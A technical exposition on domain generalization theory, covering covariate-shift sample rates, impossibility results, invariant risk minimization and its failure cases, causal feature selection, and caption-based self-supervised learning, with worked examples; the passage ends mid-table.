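Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, put a price on a common intermediate case. The source fills a space of $m_s$ dimensions, and the target lies on or very near a smooth surface of $m_t$ dimensions inside it, as one person's handwriting might within a large collection of images. If the function to be learned has smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), then $n_s$ labelled source examples are worth about

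$$n_s^{(2\beta + m_t)/(2\beta + m_s)}$$

labelled target examples. With $\beta = 1$, $m_t = 2$ and $m_s = 10$, a million source examples are worth about 100 target examples. With $\beta = 4$ they are worth about 2,200. The source covers the target completely in both cases. These figures also give a practical reason for an encoder to discard what the task does not need: by lowering the dimension of the source codes towards that of the target, it makes each source label worth more.

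The mutual information between the code and the domain is another graded substitute for exact matching. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) uses it to bound the gap in performance on new domains, under further assumptions that include low label noise. Like the distances between code distributions, this mutual information is lower for the crossed encoder (zero) than for the object encoder (about 0.02), so it cannot replace the discriminative condition.

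*Rural Readiness* (2026) studies the closest finite-sample counterpart to the IDG risk. Its learner draws labelled examples from $k$ source domains, and its error on the target may exceed that of the worst predictor whose error is at most $\beta$ on every source domain by no more than $\varepsilon$. A relaxed version also includes predictors whose error exceeds $\beta$ on a small fraction of the source domains. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the total number of examples needed that match up to logarithmic factors.

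Unlike in the IDG risk, the predictors here need only be good on the sources, not perfect, and the learner has only a sample. The guarantee is useful only if every predictor in the comparison set has a low error on the target. With photographs as the only source and an error limit of 0.1, this condition holds with the object encoder but not with the raw pictures.

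## Why some knowledge of the target is needed

Support match is a condition on every domain, including the target, so a representor who sees only source data cannot check it. Ruan and colleagues prove the stronger result that, without information about the target, no method of choosing an encoder is guaranteed to do better than a constant code, which carries no information about the input.

### An unseen input with an unexpected label

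Their proposition is for 0-1 loss. A learner with a constant code always gives the most common source label, which is "cat" in the four-picture world. Now take any encoder chosen from the source distribution alone. Suppose it beats the constant code on some target that contains every label but no input from the source. Then there are infinitely many other targets on which it does worse than the constant code. (The printed condition on the supports has a wrong subscript, which makes it impossible to satisfy. The target's support is the one that must lie outside the source's.)

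To beat the constant code on the first target, the learner must give some unseen input a different answer from the constant prediction. Ruan and colleagues build a bad target around that input. The input makes up a share $1-\delta$ of the new target, and its label there is always the constant prediction. The remaining share $\delta$ has the same distribution as the source. If $\delta = 0.1$ and the encoder has no randomness, the learner is wrong on at least 90% of this target, while the constant code is wrong on at most 10%. The learner also does worse than the constant code for any other positive $\delta$ below one half. If the encoder is random and leads to the different answer only with probability $P$, the learner's error is at least $(1-\delta)P$, and $\delta$ must be below $P/(1+P)$ to guarantee that the learner does worse.

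Even the object encoder does badly on some targets. After training on photographs, its learner predicts "dog" for the dog sketch. Suppose 90% of the target consists of dog sketches, all labeled "cat", and the other 10% are the usual photographs. The error rate is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.91$ with the object encoder and $0.1 \times 0.42 = 0.042$ with the constant encoder. The source and this target still satisfy generalized covariate shift, which does not constrain the best prediction for an input that never occurs in the source.

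A companion result covers encoders that give some unseen input a code that never occurs on the source. For any $\epsilon > 0$, there are many targets on which the worst source risk minimiser has an error rate of at least $1-\epsilon$. These targets consist almost entirely of that input, with a fixed label, and a source risk minimiser can predict any other label for its code. Here the fixed label can be an ordinary one. With the identity encoder and a target of 99% dog sketches, labelled as in the original example, a source risk minimiser that predicts "cat" for them has an error rate of about 0.89. The object encoder avoids this failure because it gives sketches only codes that photographs also have.

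### Are such targets realistic?

The proposition shows that success on unseen inputs depends on some assumption about the target, which may be explicit or may come from the network's architecture or earlier training. A target where annotators call sketches of dogs "cat" is unlikely in practice, but we judge it unlikely because we believe people use the same words for photographs and sketches. That belief is knowledge about the target, and labelled photographs do not contain it.

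Every bad target of this kind has a good counterpart, and there are infinitely many of both, so the argument does not show that domain generalization usually fails, or even that bad targets outnumber good ones. For example, if the dog sketches in the second-to-last target are labeled "dog" instead of "cat", the error rate becomes 0.01 with the object encoder and 0.942 with the constant encoder.

Ruan and colleagues suggest that the result may explain why specialised methods have not beaten ERM on standard benchmarks. It can be only part of the explanation, because it applies equally to the encoder that ERM learns. Neither approach has a guarantee, and the proposition gives no reason to expect either to do better on ordinary drawings. Finding out which does better takes experiments, such as PACS runs that withhold the target domain.

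### Unlabelled target data are not enough either

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, had already proved related results for a learner who also has a sample of unlabelled target inputs. They consider three assumptions:

- The distributions of inputs on the source and the target are similar.
- Some classifier in the learner's family has a low error on both.
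- Covariate shift holds.

No algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions, which are that source and target inputs are similar and that one classifier does well on both. The original four pictures show why similar inputs matter, since they meet the other two assumptions. The earlier example with three codes and a single threshold shows why a good common classifier is needed, since the best rule on the source was wrong on half the target.

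Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting the source to resemble the target can be risky. They construct pairs of tasks that look identical in the training data, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one task and badly damages it in the other.

Unlabelled target data can still reduce the number of labelled examples needed when the assumptions are strong enough. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study a case in which a classifier from a small known family is perfect on the target. Even then, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the number of labelled source examples can stay comparable to that in an ordinary learning problem.

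### Invariant risk minimization

A developer without target data can use several labelled source domains and an assumption about what stays the same across all domains. The best-known method of this kind is invariant risk minimization (IRM). Captions that describe photographs and sketches in the same words are another possible source of knowledge about the target.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduce it with pictures of cows and camels. Cows might stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The background predicts the animal in both countries, but the strength of the link varies, which suggests that it may fail elsewhere. Pooling the pictures hides this variation. IRM instead looks for an encoder $\phi$ from which one predictor $h$ is optimal on every source domain $e$:

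$$\min_{\phi,\,h} \sum_e R^e_{h \circ \phi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad h \in \arg\min_{h'} R^e_{h' \circ \phi} \text{ for every } e.$$

In one of their examples, $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The best prediction of $Y$ from both variables under squared error is

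$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2.$$

The coefficient of $X_2$ is 0.91 on a domain with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.95 on one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ for any value of $\sigma^2$. If a new domain sets $X_2$ to a million, a predictor that uses $X_2$ will have a very large error, while the prediction $X_1$ is as good as before.

This safety comes with a much larger error on the source domains. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the mean squared error is 10 from $X_1$ alone and 0.91 from both variables. The guarantee of Ruan and colleagues also doesn't cover this example, because the best predictor from the raw input changes with $\sigma^2$. IRM allows a code that loses information if the best predictor from that code stays the same across domains.

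The constraint compares domains only on codes they share. If photographs and sketches are both source domains, the constraint rules out the constant and crossed encoders, since the best answer for their codes differs between the two domains. It does not rule out the identity encoder, under which the two domains share no codes and which would not help a learner with cartoons.

Solving the constrained problem exactly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues propose a penalty, IRMv1. The encoder's output now serves directly as the prediction, multiplied by a number $w$ that stays fixed at 1:

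$$\min_\phi \sum_e \Big( R^e_{\phi} + \lambda \big\| \nabla_w R^e_{w\phi} \big|_{w=1} \big\|^2 \Big).$$

The gradient is zero when a small change of scale would not improve the predictions on that domain. The weight $\lambda$ balances low source risk against this form of invariance.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested IRMv1 on coloured MNIST digits. The label is whether the digit is low or high, with a quarter of the labels flipped, so predicting from shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy in any domain. Colour agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of images in the two source domains, but in only 10% in the target. ERM relied mainly on colour and did worse than chance on the target. IRMv1 relied less on colour and did better on the target than ERM, but worse on the source domains.

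*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, 2021) found that the penalty can miss the invariance it is meant to find, because it is much weaker than the original constraint. The resulting predictor can do worse than ERM on new domains. This can happen even when the source distributions are known exactly, and sampling error makes it worse.

### How many source domains IRM needs

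Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance on the source domains extends to all domains when everything is linear and the source domains are varied enough. With $d$ input dimensions and a code of rank $r$, the theorem requires more than $d - r + d/r$ source domains. For $d = 100$ and $r = 10$, that means more than 100 domains, although two were often enough in their experiments. They left the nonlinear case open.

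Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a sharper answer for a specific model. A label $y$ is 1 or −1, with the same proportions on every domain. It determines the means of two groups of hidden features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The stable features $z_c$ have the same distribution on every domain, while the mean and variance of the unstable features $z_e$ depend on the domain. The learner has unlimited data from $E$ source domains and can in principle recover both groups of features from the input.

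If the input is a linear function of the features, the best predictor from the stable features alone is the optimum of IRM only when the number of training domains, $E$, exceeds the number of unstable features, $d_e$. Otherwise, if the unstable features' domain means are linearly independent, some combination of unstable features also satisfies IRM's invariance condition.

An example with two source domains and two unstable features shows this. Let all variances be 1 and let the labels be balanced. When the label is 1, the unstable features have means $(2,0)$ on one domain and $(0,2)$ on the other. Neither feature is reliable on its own, but their sum has mean 2 on both domains, so the best way to use the sum is the same on both. There is also one stable feature with mean 1, and on the target the unstable means are $(-2,-2)$. All three predictors in the table satisfy the IRM constraint.

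| Features used | Error on each source domain | Error on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Sum of unstable features | 7.9% | 99.8% |
| Both | 4.2% | 95.8% |

IRM selects the predictors with lower source risk, and these are the ones that fail. A third source domain would remove the problem unless its means happened to lie on the line through those of the first two. But real images may have thousands of unstable features, and developers rarely have that many domains.

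In the nonlinear case, more domains do not help in the same way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an encoder that outputs only the stable features for inputs that resemble the source data, and all the features for other inputs. Its IRMv1 penalty is tiny because it outputs the unstable features for almost no source inputs. With 100 unstable features of variance 1, one version of the construction differs from the ideal predictor on at most about four source inputs in a million.

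On a target whose unstable features have a sufficiently different mean, nearly every input falls in the second group, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the unstable features point strongly enough towards the wrong label, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the source domains must roughly cover the possible targets, in which case we could expect ERM to do just as well. As with unmatched supports, the training objective does not control the predictor's behaviour away from the source data.

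### Which property stays the same

Some methods keep the distribution of codes fixed across domains, others the distribution of codes for each label, and others the distribution of labels for each code. Wang and Veitch (2022) show in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* that the right choice depends on how the data arise. They consider hidden factors, such as the lighting in a clinic, that affect the input but not the label. These factors and the label share a common cause whose distribution varies between domains. For example, the lights might stay on more often for patients with poor eyesight, and some clinics may see more such patients than others.

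Their ideal code predicts the label as well as possible while remaining unaffected by the hidden factors. They prove that every shift of this kind has one of three causal structures.

| Structure | Example | What stays the same for the ideal code | Is a source-trained predictor still optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes the input | Eye disease from a photo of the retina | Codes given the label | Nearly, if label proportions change little |
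| Confounded outcome | Whether readers find a review helpful, from its text | Codes | No guarantee |
| Confounded descendant: the input contains causes and effects of the label | Disease from a range of medical tests | Labels given the code | Yes |

Enforcing the wrong property can make a code depend more on the hidden factors. It can also rule out a good code such as the object encoder, which preserves only the distribution of labels given the code.

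IRM suits the confounded-descendant structure. In the anti-causal case, the frequency of each label can change, which changes the best predictor, as in the earlier example of a disease becoming rarer. Reweighting the source domains to have the same label proportions makes a version of IRM suitable again. Wang and Veitch point out that coloured MNIST is anti-causal, and that IRM failed on a simpler version of it when they let the label proportions vary.

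Anti-causal problems also undermine the common advice to predict from the causes of the label, because the input contains only the label's effects. For these problems, Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, learn a representation with separate stable and unstable parts. The stable part supports a predictor that works across domains, and the unstable part allows fast adaptation to a new domain. They report that the method works on synthetic and real data.

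### Do causal predictors transfer better?

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the advice on 16 tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used existing research to choose a small set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome and a larger set of features that arguably do. In the diabetes task, the smaller set includes education and past smoking. Obesity is only in the larger set, because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure is in neither, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

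They trained a range of models on each set and on all available features, and chose among them by accuracy on held-out source data. In every task, models with all features were more accurate on both the source and the target than models restricted to one of the sets. Their accuracy also fell no more from source to target, within the margin of error. Using effects of the outcome as features alongside its causes improved target accuracy. On the eight tasks with enough source domains to run them, IRM and similar methods did about as well as ordinary models restricted to the causal or arguably causal features.

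In theory, causal predictors have the lowest worst-case risk when the data include every cause of the outcome and the other variables may change without limit. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute this, but argue that tabular data of this kind are unlikely to meet these assumptions. The causal sets also left out many features, and the set for predicting hospital deaths had 5 of the 7,491 available.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three tasks where causal predictors did especially badly. Many of the supposedly causal features, such as place of birth in the income task, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the outcome, while many of the other features had almost none. Either the causal labels were wrong or the data lacked some common cause, so the comparison did not test predictors whose relation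 to the outcome was stable.

They also built a case in which the causal predictor wins. The outcome is $y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ holds the features they treat as non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. Training uses $s = 1$. If $b^\top r$ has variance $V$ and is independent of $x$, the mean squared errors on a target with another value of $s$ are

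$$\text{all features: } 1 + (1-s)^2V, \qquad \text{causal feature: } 1 + s^2V.$$

With $V = 1$, the errors with and without the extra features are 1 and 2 when nothing changes ($s=1$), and 5 and 2 when the relation reverses ($s=-1$), the two cases tested. The errors are equal at $s = 1/2$, so leaving out the extra features reduces the error only when they lose more than half of their effect.

Hidden common causes can also make non-causal features useful. According to *When Shifts Happen*, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, such features can carry information about a hidden variable whose distribution differs between domains. Including them reduces the change in the distribution of labels given the code. In one comparison, a boosted-tree model's target accuracy was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. An ordinary neural network reached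 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3% with the same feature sets, so using all features was not always best. IRM reached only 61.2%, 63.0% and 64.9%.

### Small samples and a few target labels

These theories mostly assume unlimited source data. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, studies a learner with $N$ examples from each of $E$ source domains and no target data. If no loss exceeds $M$, the bound has the form

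$$R_h^t - \hat R(h) \;\le\; \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2EN}} + 2\sqrt{2}\,M\,\bar d_{JS}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\beta$ limits how much the training loss can change when one source domain is replaced by another, and $\bar d_{JS}$ is the average Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target. Zheng argues that a stronger penalty on complex predictors lowers $\beta$, which matters most when data are scarce. Such a penalty can also raise the training loss, so a smaller gap need not mean a lower target risk.

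The first term is too small as stated, because the proof rescales the deviation on only one side of an inequality. Consider 100 domains with one example each, and a fixed predictor that is wrong half the time. The chance that its training error is at least five points too high is about 18%, but the theorem implies it is below $e^{-4999}$. The second term does not depend on this step, and no amount of source data reduces it. Zheng writes that nothing can be done about it without access to the target. When the domains have no inputs in common, the second term is about $2.4M$, more than the largest possible loss, so the bound gives no information for domains such as photographs and sketches, where one is needed.

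*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with many source examples and a small number $n_Q$ of labelled target examples. The developer has partial causal knowledge, which gives a list of feature sets whose relation to the outcome may be stable. In a skin cancer example, one set contains only causes of the disease, and another adds a symptom whose relation to the disease may differ between two groups of patients. The method fits a predictor for each set on the source and uses the target examples to choose among them.

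Whether this works depends on the margin, the difference in target risk between the best candidate and the others. With $K$ candidates, a margin of order $\log K / n_Q$ is enough if the source sample is large and the inputs do not shift too much. Simple cross-validation may need a margin of order $1/\sqrt{n_Q}$. With 100 target examples, these margins are about 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants and the logarithm. In favourable cases, the number of target examples needed for an excess risk of $\epsilon$ falls from order $d/\epsilon$ to order $d$, where $d$ is the number of features. For $d = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it falls from thousands to tens, again ignoring constants.

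Kostin and colleagues also prove that the margin requirement is necessary. If the margin is too small, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better of two candidates, even with unlimited source data. In linear causal models, large shifts produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the target differs greatly from the source.

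## Learning without labels: which augmentations are enough

To find an optimal encoder using the theorem, the representor must minimise the risk on all domains at once, which requires labels from every domain, including the target. Ruan and colleagues show that unlabelled inputs can be enough if each is paired with a suitable augmentation, such as a caption. The captions then link photographs to sketches, which labelled photographs alone do not.

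### Self-supervised learning and mutual information

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder without human labels, on a task built from the data itself. Contrastive learning, a common version, takes random crops of each image, alters their colours, and trains the encoder to give crops of the same image similar codes and crops of different images dissimilar ones. The encoder learns to ignore what varies between crops of the same image. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), different alterations teach different invariances, and some suit a given task better than others. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, matches each image with its accompanying text instead of a second crop.

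A crop or a caption is an augmentation $A$, drawn at random given the input $X$. The mutual information between the augmentation and the code is

$$I[A;Z] = H[A] - H[A \mid Z],$$

the amount by which knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the augmentation. If half the captions read "a cat" and half "a dog", the uncertainty $H[A]$ is 1 bit. A code that reveals the animal removes all of it, so $I[A;Z]$ is 1 bit, while a constant code removes none.

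### The two properties

An augmentation groups two inputs $x$ and $x'$ together if they have the same distribution of augmentations, $p(A \mid x) = p(A \mid x')$. Ruan and colleagues require these groups to meet two conditions.

The augmentation must be Bayes-preserving, so that inputs in the same group have the same best prediction:

$$p(A \mid x) = p(A \mid x') \;\Longrightarrow\; f^*(x) = f^*(x').$$

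It must also be domain-agnostic, which means that every group has a member in every domain:

$$\{p(A \mid x) : x \in \operatorname{supp}(p_d)\} = \{p(A \mid x) : x \in \mathcal{X}\} \quad \text{for every domain } d,$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all inputs. The groups may be more common in one domain than in another.

Together, the two properties imply that the same set of best predictions occurs in every domain, which is one of the theorem's premises. This is because each best prediction belongs to a group that has a member in every domain.

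### The result and its proof

Proposition 2 of Ruan and colleagues covers augmentations with both properties. Under the theorem's other premises, every solution of

$$\max_{p_{Z \mid X}} I[A;Z] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{supp}(p_{Z \mid d}) = \operatorname{supp}(p_Z) \text{ for every domain } d$$

has the lowest possible IDG risk. The proof also assumes that $H[A]$ is finite and that there are at least as many codes as groups.

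**The augmentation serves as the label.** The encoder does not affect $H[A]$, so maximising $I[A;Z]$ means minimising $H[A \mid Z]$, the lowest log-loss achievable when predicting the augmentation $A$ from the code $Z$. The representor is therefore solving an ordinary prediction problem with captions in place of labels.

Under log-loss, the unique best prediction for an input $x$ is the distribution $p(A \mid x)$. It is the same on every domain because the augmentation depends only on the input. This would fail if, for example, websites captioned the same picture differently. Because the augmentation is also domain-agnostic, the same set of best predictions occurs on every domain. By the existence result, some encoder therefore matches the supports and lowers $H[A \mid Z]$ to its minimum, $H[A \mid X]$. One such encoder gives each group of inputs with the same best prediction its own code.

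Every other solution must reach the same minimum, so by the earlier result on discriminative codes, $p(A \mid z) = p(A \mid x)$ for every $x$ and $z$ that occur together. All inputs that can produce the code $z$ are therefore in one group, and they share a best prediction because the augmentation is Bayes-preserving. The predictor $h^*(z) = f^*(x)$, where $x$ is any input that can produce $z$, has risk $R[Y \mid X]$. The code is therefore discriminative, its supports match, and the theorem applies.

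### Four augmentations for the four pictures

The table gives $I[A;Z]$ in bits for three of the earlier encoders, with equal weight on photographs and sketches. It assumes that each crop could have come from only one of the four pictures.

| Augmentation | Bayes-preserving | Domain-agnostic | Identity | Object | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop with altered colours | yes | no | 1.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
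| Picture of the same animal, any domain | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Picture of the same animal, same domain | yes | no | 1.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Caption "a cat" or "a dog" | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With captions, the crossed encoder scores zero, because each of its codes is as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The identity encoder scores as high as the object encoder but fails support match, so only the object encoder passes both tests.

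With crops, the object encoder scores higher than the crossed encoder only because its two codes are equally common. If 60% of the sketches showed cats, as in the photographs, the crossed encoder would score 1.00 bits and the object encoder 0.97. Random encoders can score higher than either. One of the earlier near misses, the identity encoder with a little random noise, matches the supports, and its score can be arbitrarily close to 1.97 bits but never equal it. The constrained problem therefore has no solution, and an encoder that nearly solves it can be almost useless for transfer.

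Drawing another picture of the same animal from the same domain always returns the same picture, since each domain has only one picture of each animal. Drawing from any domain works, but requires knowing which pictures show the same animal. Pairing every picture with a photograph of its animal would work equally well. The augmentations do not need to cover every domain, as long as they do not reveal which domain the input came from.

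### Captions that say too much or too little

Some captions name the medium. If every sketch's caption reads "a sketch of a cat" or "a sketch of a dog" and no photograph's does, the four pictures form four groups, and captions are no better than crops. Even a rare mention breaks the exact definition, but recording the medium then helps training little. If 1% of sketch captions mention it, a code that separates photographs from sketches carries only 0.005 bits more about the caption than the object code does, compared with 0.97 bits more if all of them mention it. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that captions may refer to a "sketch", but call them nearly domain-agnostic because images with similar content often get similar descriptions whatever their style.

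A caption can also omit what the task needs. If the task is to tell poodles from terriers and every caption says "a dog", the two breeds form one group with two best predictions. An encoder that merges them can solve the constrained problem, so the guarantee no longer holds. In theory, this problem goes away if even 1% of poodle captions say "poodle", because the breeds then have different caption distributions and fall into different groups. The definitions count any difference, however small, so the first property is easy to satisfy and the second is easy to violate.

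When the representor does not know the task, the groups determine which tasks the code can be used for. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) uses the term maximal invariant for a function that gives each group its own value. Such a function keeps all the information needed for any task whose answer is the same throughout each group. More detailed captions make the groups smaller and so allow more tasks, but every group must still have a member in every domain, and there may be no sketch that anyone would caption "a wet terrier on a pier at dusk".

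A linear predictor also needs a code with enough dimensions, and *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* (2022) lists this as a requirement. One dimension was too few in the earlier example of three codes on a line.

An augmentation can have both properties only if every best prediction occurs in every domain. If no sketch shows a dog, for example, no augmentation can have both, so better captions cannot help.

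### Evidence and theory on captions

In *Tell, Don't Show!*, Kalluri, Majumder and Chandraker (2024) compared an image classifier with a text classifier on photographs from the United States and Asia. The text classifier used the tags and descriptions that came with the photographs. When moved from one region to the other, the image classifier lost 17.1% in accuracy and the text classifier lost 9.5%. The text classifier's loss is only a rough measure of how domain-agnostic the text was, because a classifier can also lose accuracy when the same descriptions become more or less common.

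Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, study captions that always omit some features of an image, such as size, and sometimes misreport others, such as colour. Their theory uses an image encoder $f_x$ and a text encoder $f_t$, which minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_x(X) - f_t(A)\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(f_x(X)) + H(f_t(A))\big).$$

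The first term pulls the code of an image towards the code of its caption, and the entropy terms spread the codes out. The best encoders provably depend only on features that captions always state correctly, because an image code that varied with anything else could not always equal the caption's code.

This objective treats unreliable words differently than mutual information does. Suppose someone swaps "sketch" and "photo" in a tenth of the captions. The words still carry information about the medium, so maximising $I[A;Z]$ still rewards a code that records it. In the theory of Cai and colleagues, any positive rate of random errors removes a feature from the code. That helps if the feature is the medium but does harm if it is the breed. However, the theorem assumes that the code has exactly as many dimensions as there are reliable features, a number a developer would not normally know.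 The contrastive loss used in practice may also have different optima.

In simulations with ten features, Cai and colleagues found that omitted features were almost impossible to predict from the code when the features were independent, and partly predictable when they were correlated. Leaving out features whose distribution later shifted improved classification after the shift. The researchers also counted how often captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, mention various concepts. On average, 2.16% of captions mention a given colour, and about 0.012% mention a given kind of photo editing. These percentages cover all captions, including those for images that don't show the concept, so they don't measure how often captions leave out a concept that is present.

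Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* that captions which only name the class give no gain in robustness. This seems to conflict with Proposition 2. In their example, every training image labelled "tree" has green leaves, but bare trees appear in the background of wolf images. A caption that mentions those trees helps the model separate trees from greenness, but the caption "wolf" does not.

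In one model, linear encoders classify an image by comparing its code with the codes of class descriptions. Suppose there are 200 classes, misleading features are twice as strong as the real ones, and features from other classes appear at half strength. Accuracy on the new distribution is then 100% if captions mention each feature other than the class's own more than 44% of the time, and at most 50% if they mention these features less often.

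The two results assume different training data. Proposition 2 assumes that the representor receives inputs from every domain, including bare trees captioned "tree", and requires the supports to match. The training data of Xue and colleagues contain no such images, so details in other captions have to make up for their absence. Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, also try to prevent reliance on misleading features, but by changing how they sample training batches. They prove that the best worst-case performance is achievable if such features are independent of the label within every batch.

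Ruan and colleagues suggest that a video's sound could be another domain-agnostic augmentation. But according to *Not All Pairs Align* (2026), sound and picture often share little meaning. Music over a video of a cat, for instance, may have nothing to do with the cat, so the pairing need not be Bayes-preserving. The paper's method uses captions during training to give such pairs less weight.

### Transfer with other augmentations

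Proposition 2 gives a sufficient condition, so it does not show that crops must fail. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) proves that crops can succeed when the learner is restricted to a linear classifier. Its example also has four pictures: a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photo. The encoder trains on all four without labels, and the classifier then trains on labelled sketches.

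Augmentations can make one picture look like another. A tight crop may hide what distinguishes a clock from a butterfly, and removing colour may make a photo look like a sketch. Suppose an augmentation leaves both class and medium unchanged with probability 0.60, changes only the medium with probability 0.20, only the class with 0.15, and both with 0.05. There are four ways to describe the pictures with a single number, and each has a strength (an eigenvalue, up to a common factor) that depends on how well augmentation preserves it:

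| What the number records | Strength |
|---|---|
| Nothing (constant) | 1.00 |
| Class | $(0.60+0.20-0.15-0.05)^2 = 0.36$ |
| Medium | $(0.60+0.15-0.20-0.05)^2 = 0.25$ |
| Crossed pairing | $(0.60+0.05-0.20-0.15)^2 = 0.09$ |

With three numbers per code, the version of contrastive learning that they analyse keeps the three strongest patterns and drops the crossed pairing, which would group the clock sketch with the butterfly photo. The medium does not vary among the sketches, so a linear classifier that separates them by the widest margin uses only the class. It classifies every photo correctly, even though no photo has the same code as a sketch. If we swap the probabilities 0.20 and 0.05, the encoder drops the class and keeps the crossed pairing, and the widest-margin classifier gets every photo wrong.

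Their general condition is that an augmentation is most likely to change neither the class nor the medium, and least likely to change both. This is consistent with the theorem of Ruan and colleagues, which does not restrict the learner to linear classifiers.

Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, found one dataset where the condition appears to hold and one where it does not. To estimate how easily augmentations make two kinds of image look alike, they trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart and measured its error.

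| Dataset | Only domain differs | Only class differs | Both differ | Target score without pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours, new hospitals | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 | 65.2 (accuracy) | 91.4 |
| iWildCam: animals, new cameras | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 30.4 (macro F1) | 31.2 |

On iWildCam, images that differed in both class and domain were slightly easier to confuse than images that differed only in class, and contrastive pre-training barely helped. Two datasets with such small differences are weak evidence on their own. But Shen and colleagues had found that a formula based on the same measures, with two fitted exponents, explained 78% of the variation in accuracy gains across 12 pairs of image domains.

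Qu and Xie add augmentations designed for the known shift when they fine-tune the encoder on labelled data. For iWildCam, they paste each animal onto backgrounds from other cameras that have recorded the same species. This makes the background less informative about the camera, which brings the augmentation closer to being domain-agnostic. With this addition, they improve on the best previous iWildCam result for the same network by 0.9 points.

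Such methods still depend on which domains the encoder sees in training. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) shows that an encoder trained on only some of the domains can fail on a new one, even with the lowest possible contrastive loss. The paper proposes stronger augmentations and links between images of the same class in different domains. But *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out that augmentations that are too strong also make images of different classes overlap.

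## Training objectives that approximate the two conditions

Gradient descent cannot solve the constrained problem of Proposition 2 directly. Supports either match or do not, so the constraint gives no gradient, and nobody can compute $I[A;Z]$ exactly from a sample of images and captions. Ruan and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty, which they call a domain bottleneck, and minimise

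$$-I[A;Z] + \lambda\,B[Z,D].$$

Here $D$ is the domain an input comes from, $B$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. The first term rewards information in the code about the caption, and the second penalises information about the domain.

### What the penalty has to achieve

Consider only the codes that keep all the available information about the augmentation. A suitable penalty must reach its minimum, among these codes, only where the supports match. The mutual information $I[Z;D]$ does this. Let $M(X)$ be the group of an input, as defined by its distribution of captions. A code that keeps all the information about the caption determines the group, and therefore

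$$I[Z;D] = I[M(X);D] + I[Z;D \mid M(X)].$$

The encoder does not affect the first term. The second term is zero only if the codes within each group have the same distribution on every domain. If the augmentation is domain-agnostic, every group occurs in every domain, so the supports match when the second term is zero.

This is stricter than the theorem requires, since it also equalises frequencies within a group. The extra strictness helps with finite samples. In the earlier near-miss example, photographs and sketches of the same animal exchange codes 1% of the time. That encoder satisfies support match, but its code carries 0.92 bits of information about the domain, compared with 0.03 bits for the object encoder.

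For the object encoder, the term $I[M(X);D]$ is 0.03 bits because the two domains contain different proportions of cats. A penalty of exactly zero would require the codes to have the same distribution in both domains, and the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues would then apply again. The constant and crossed encoders have zero penalty, so their loss comes entirely from the first term.

The next table gives $I[A;Z] - \lambda I[Z;D]$ in bits, with equal weight on the two domains. A higher score is better.

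| Encoder | Score with captions | Score with crops |
|---|---|---|
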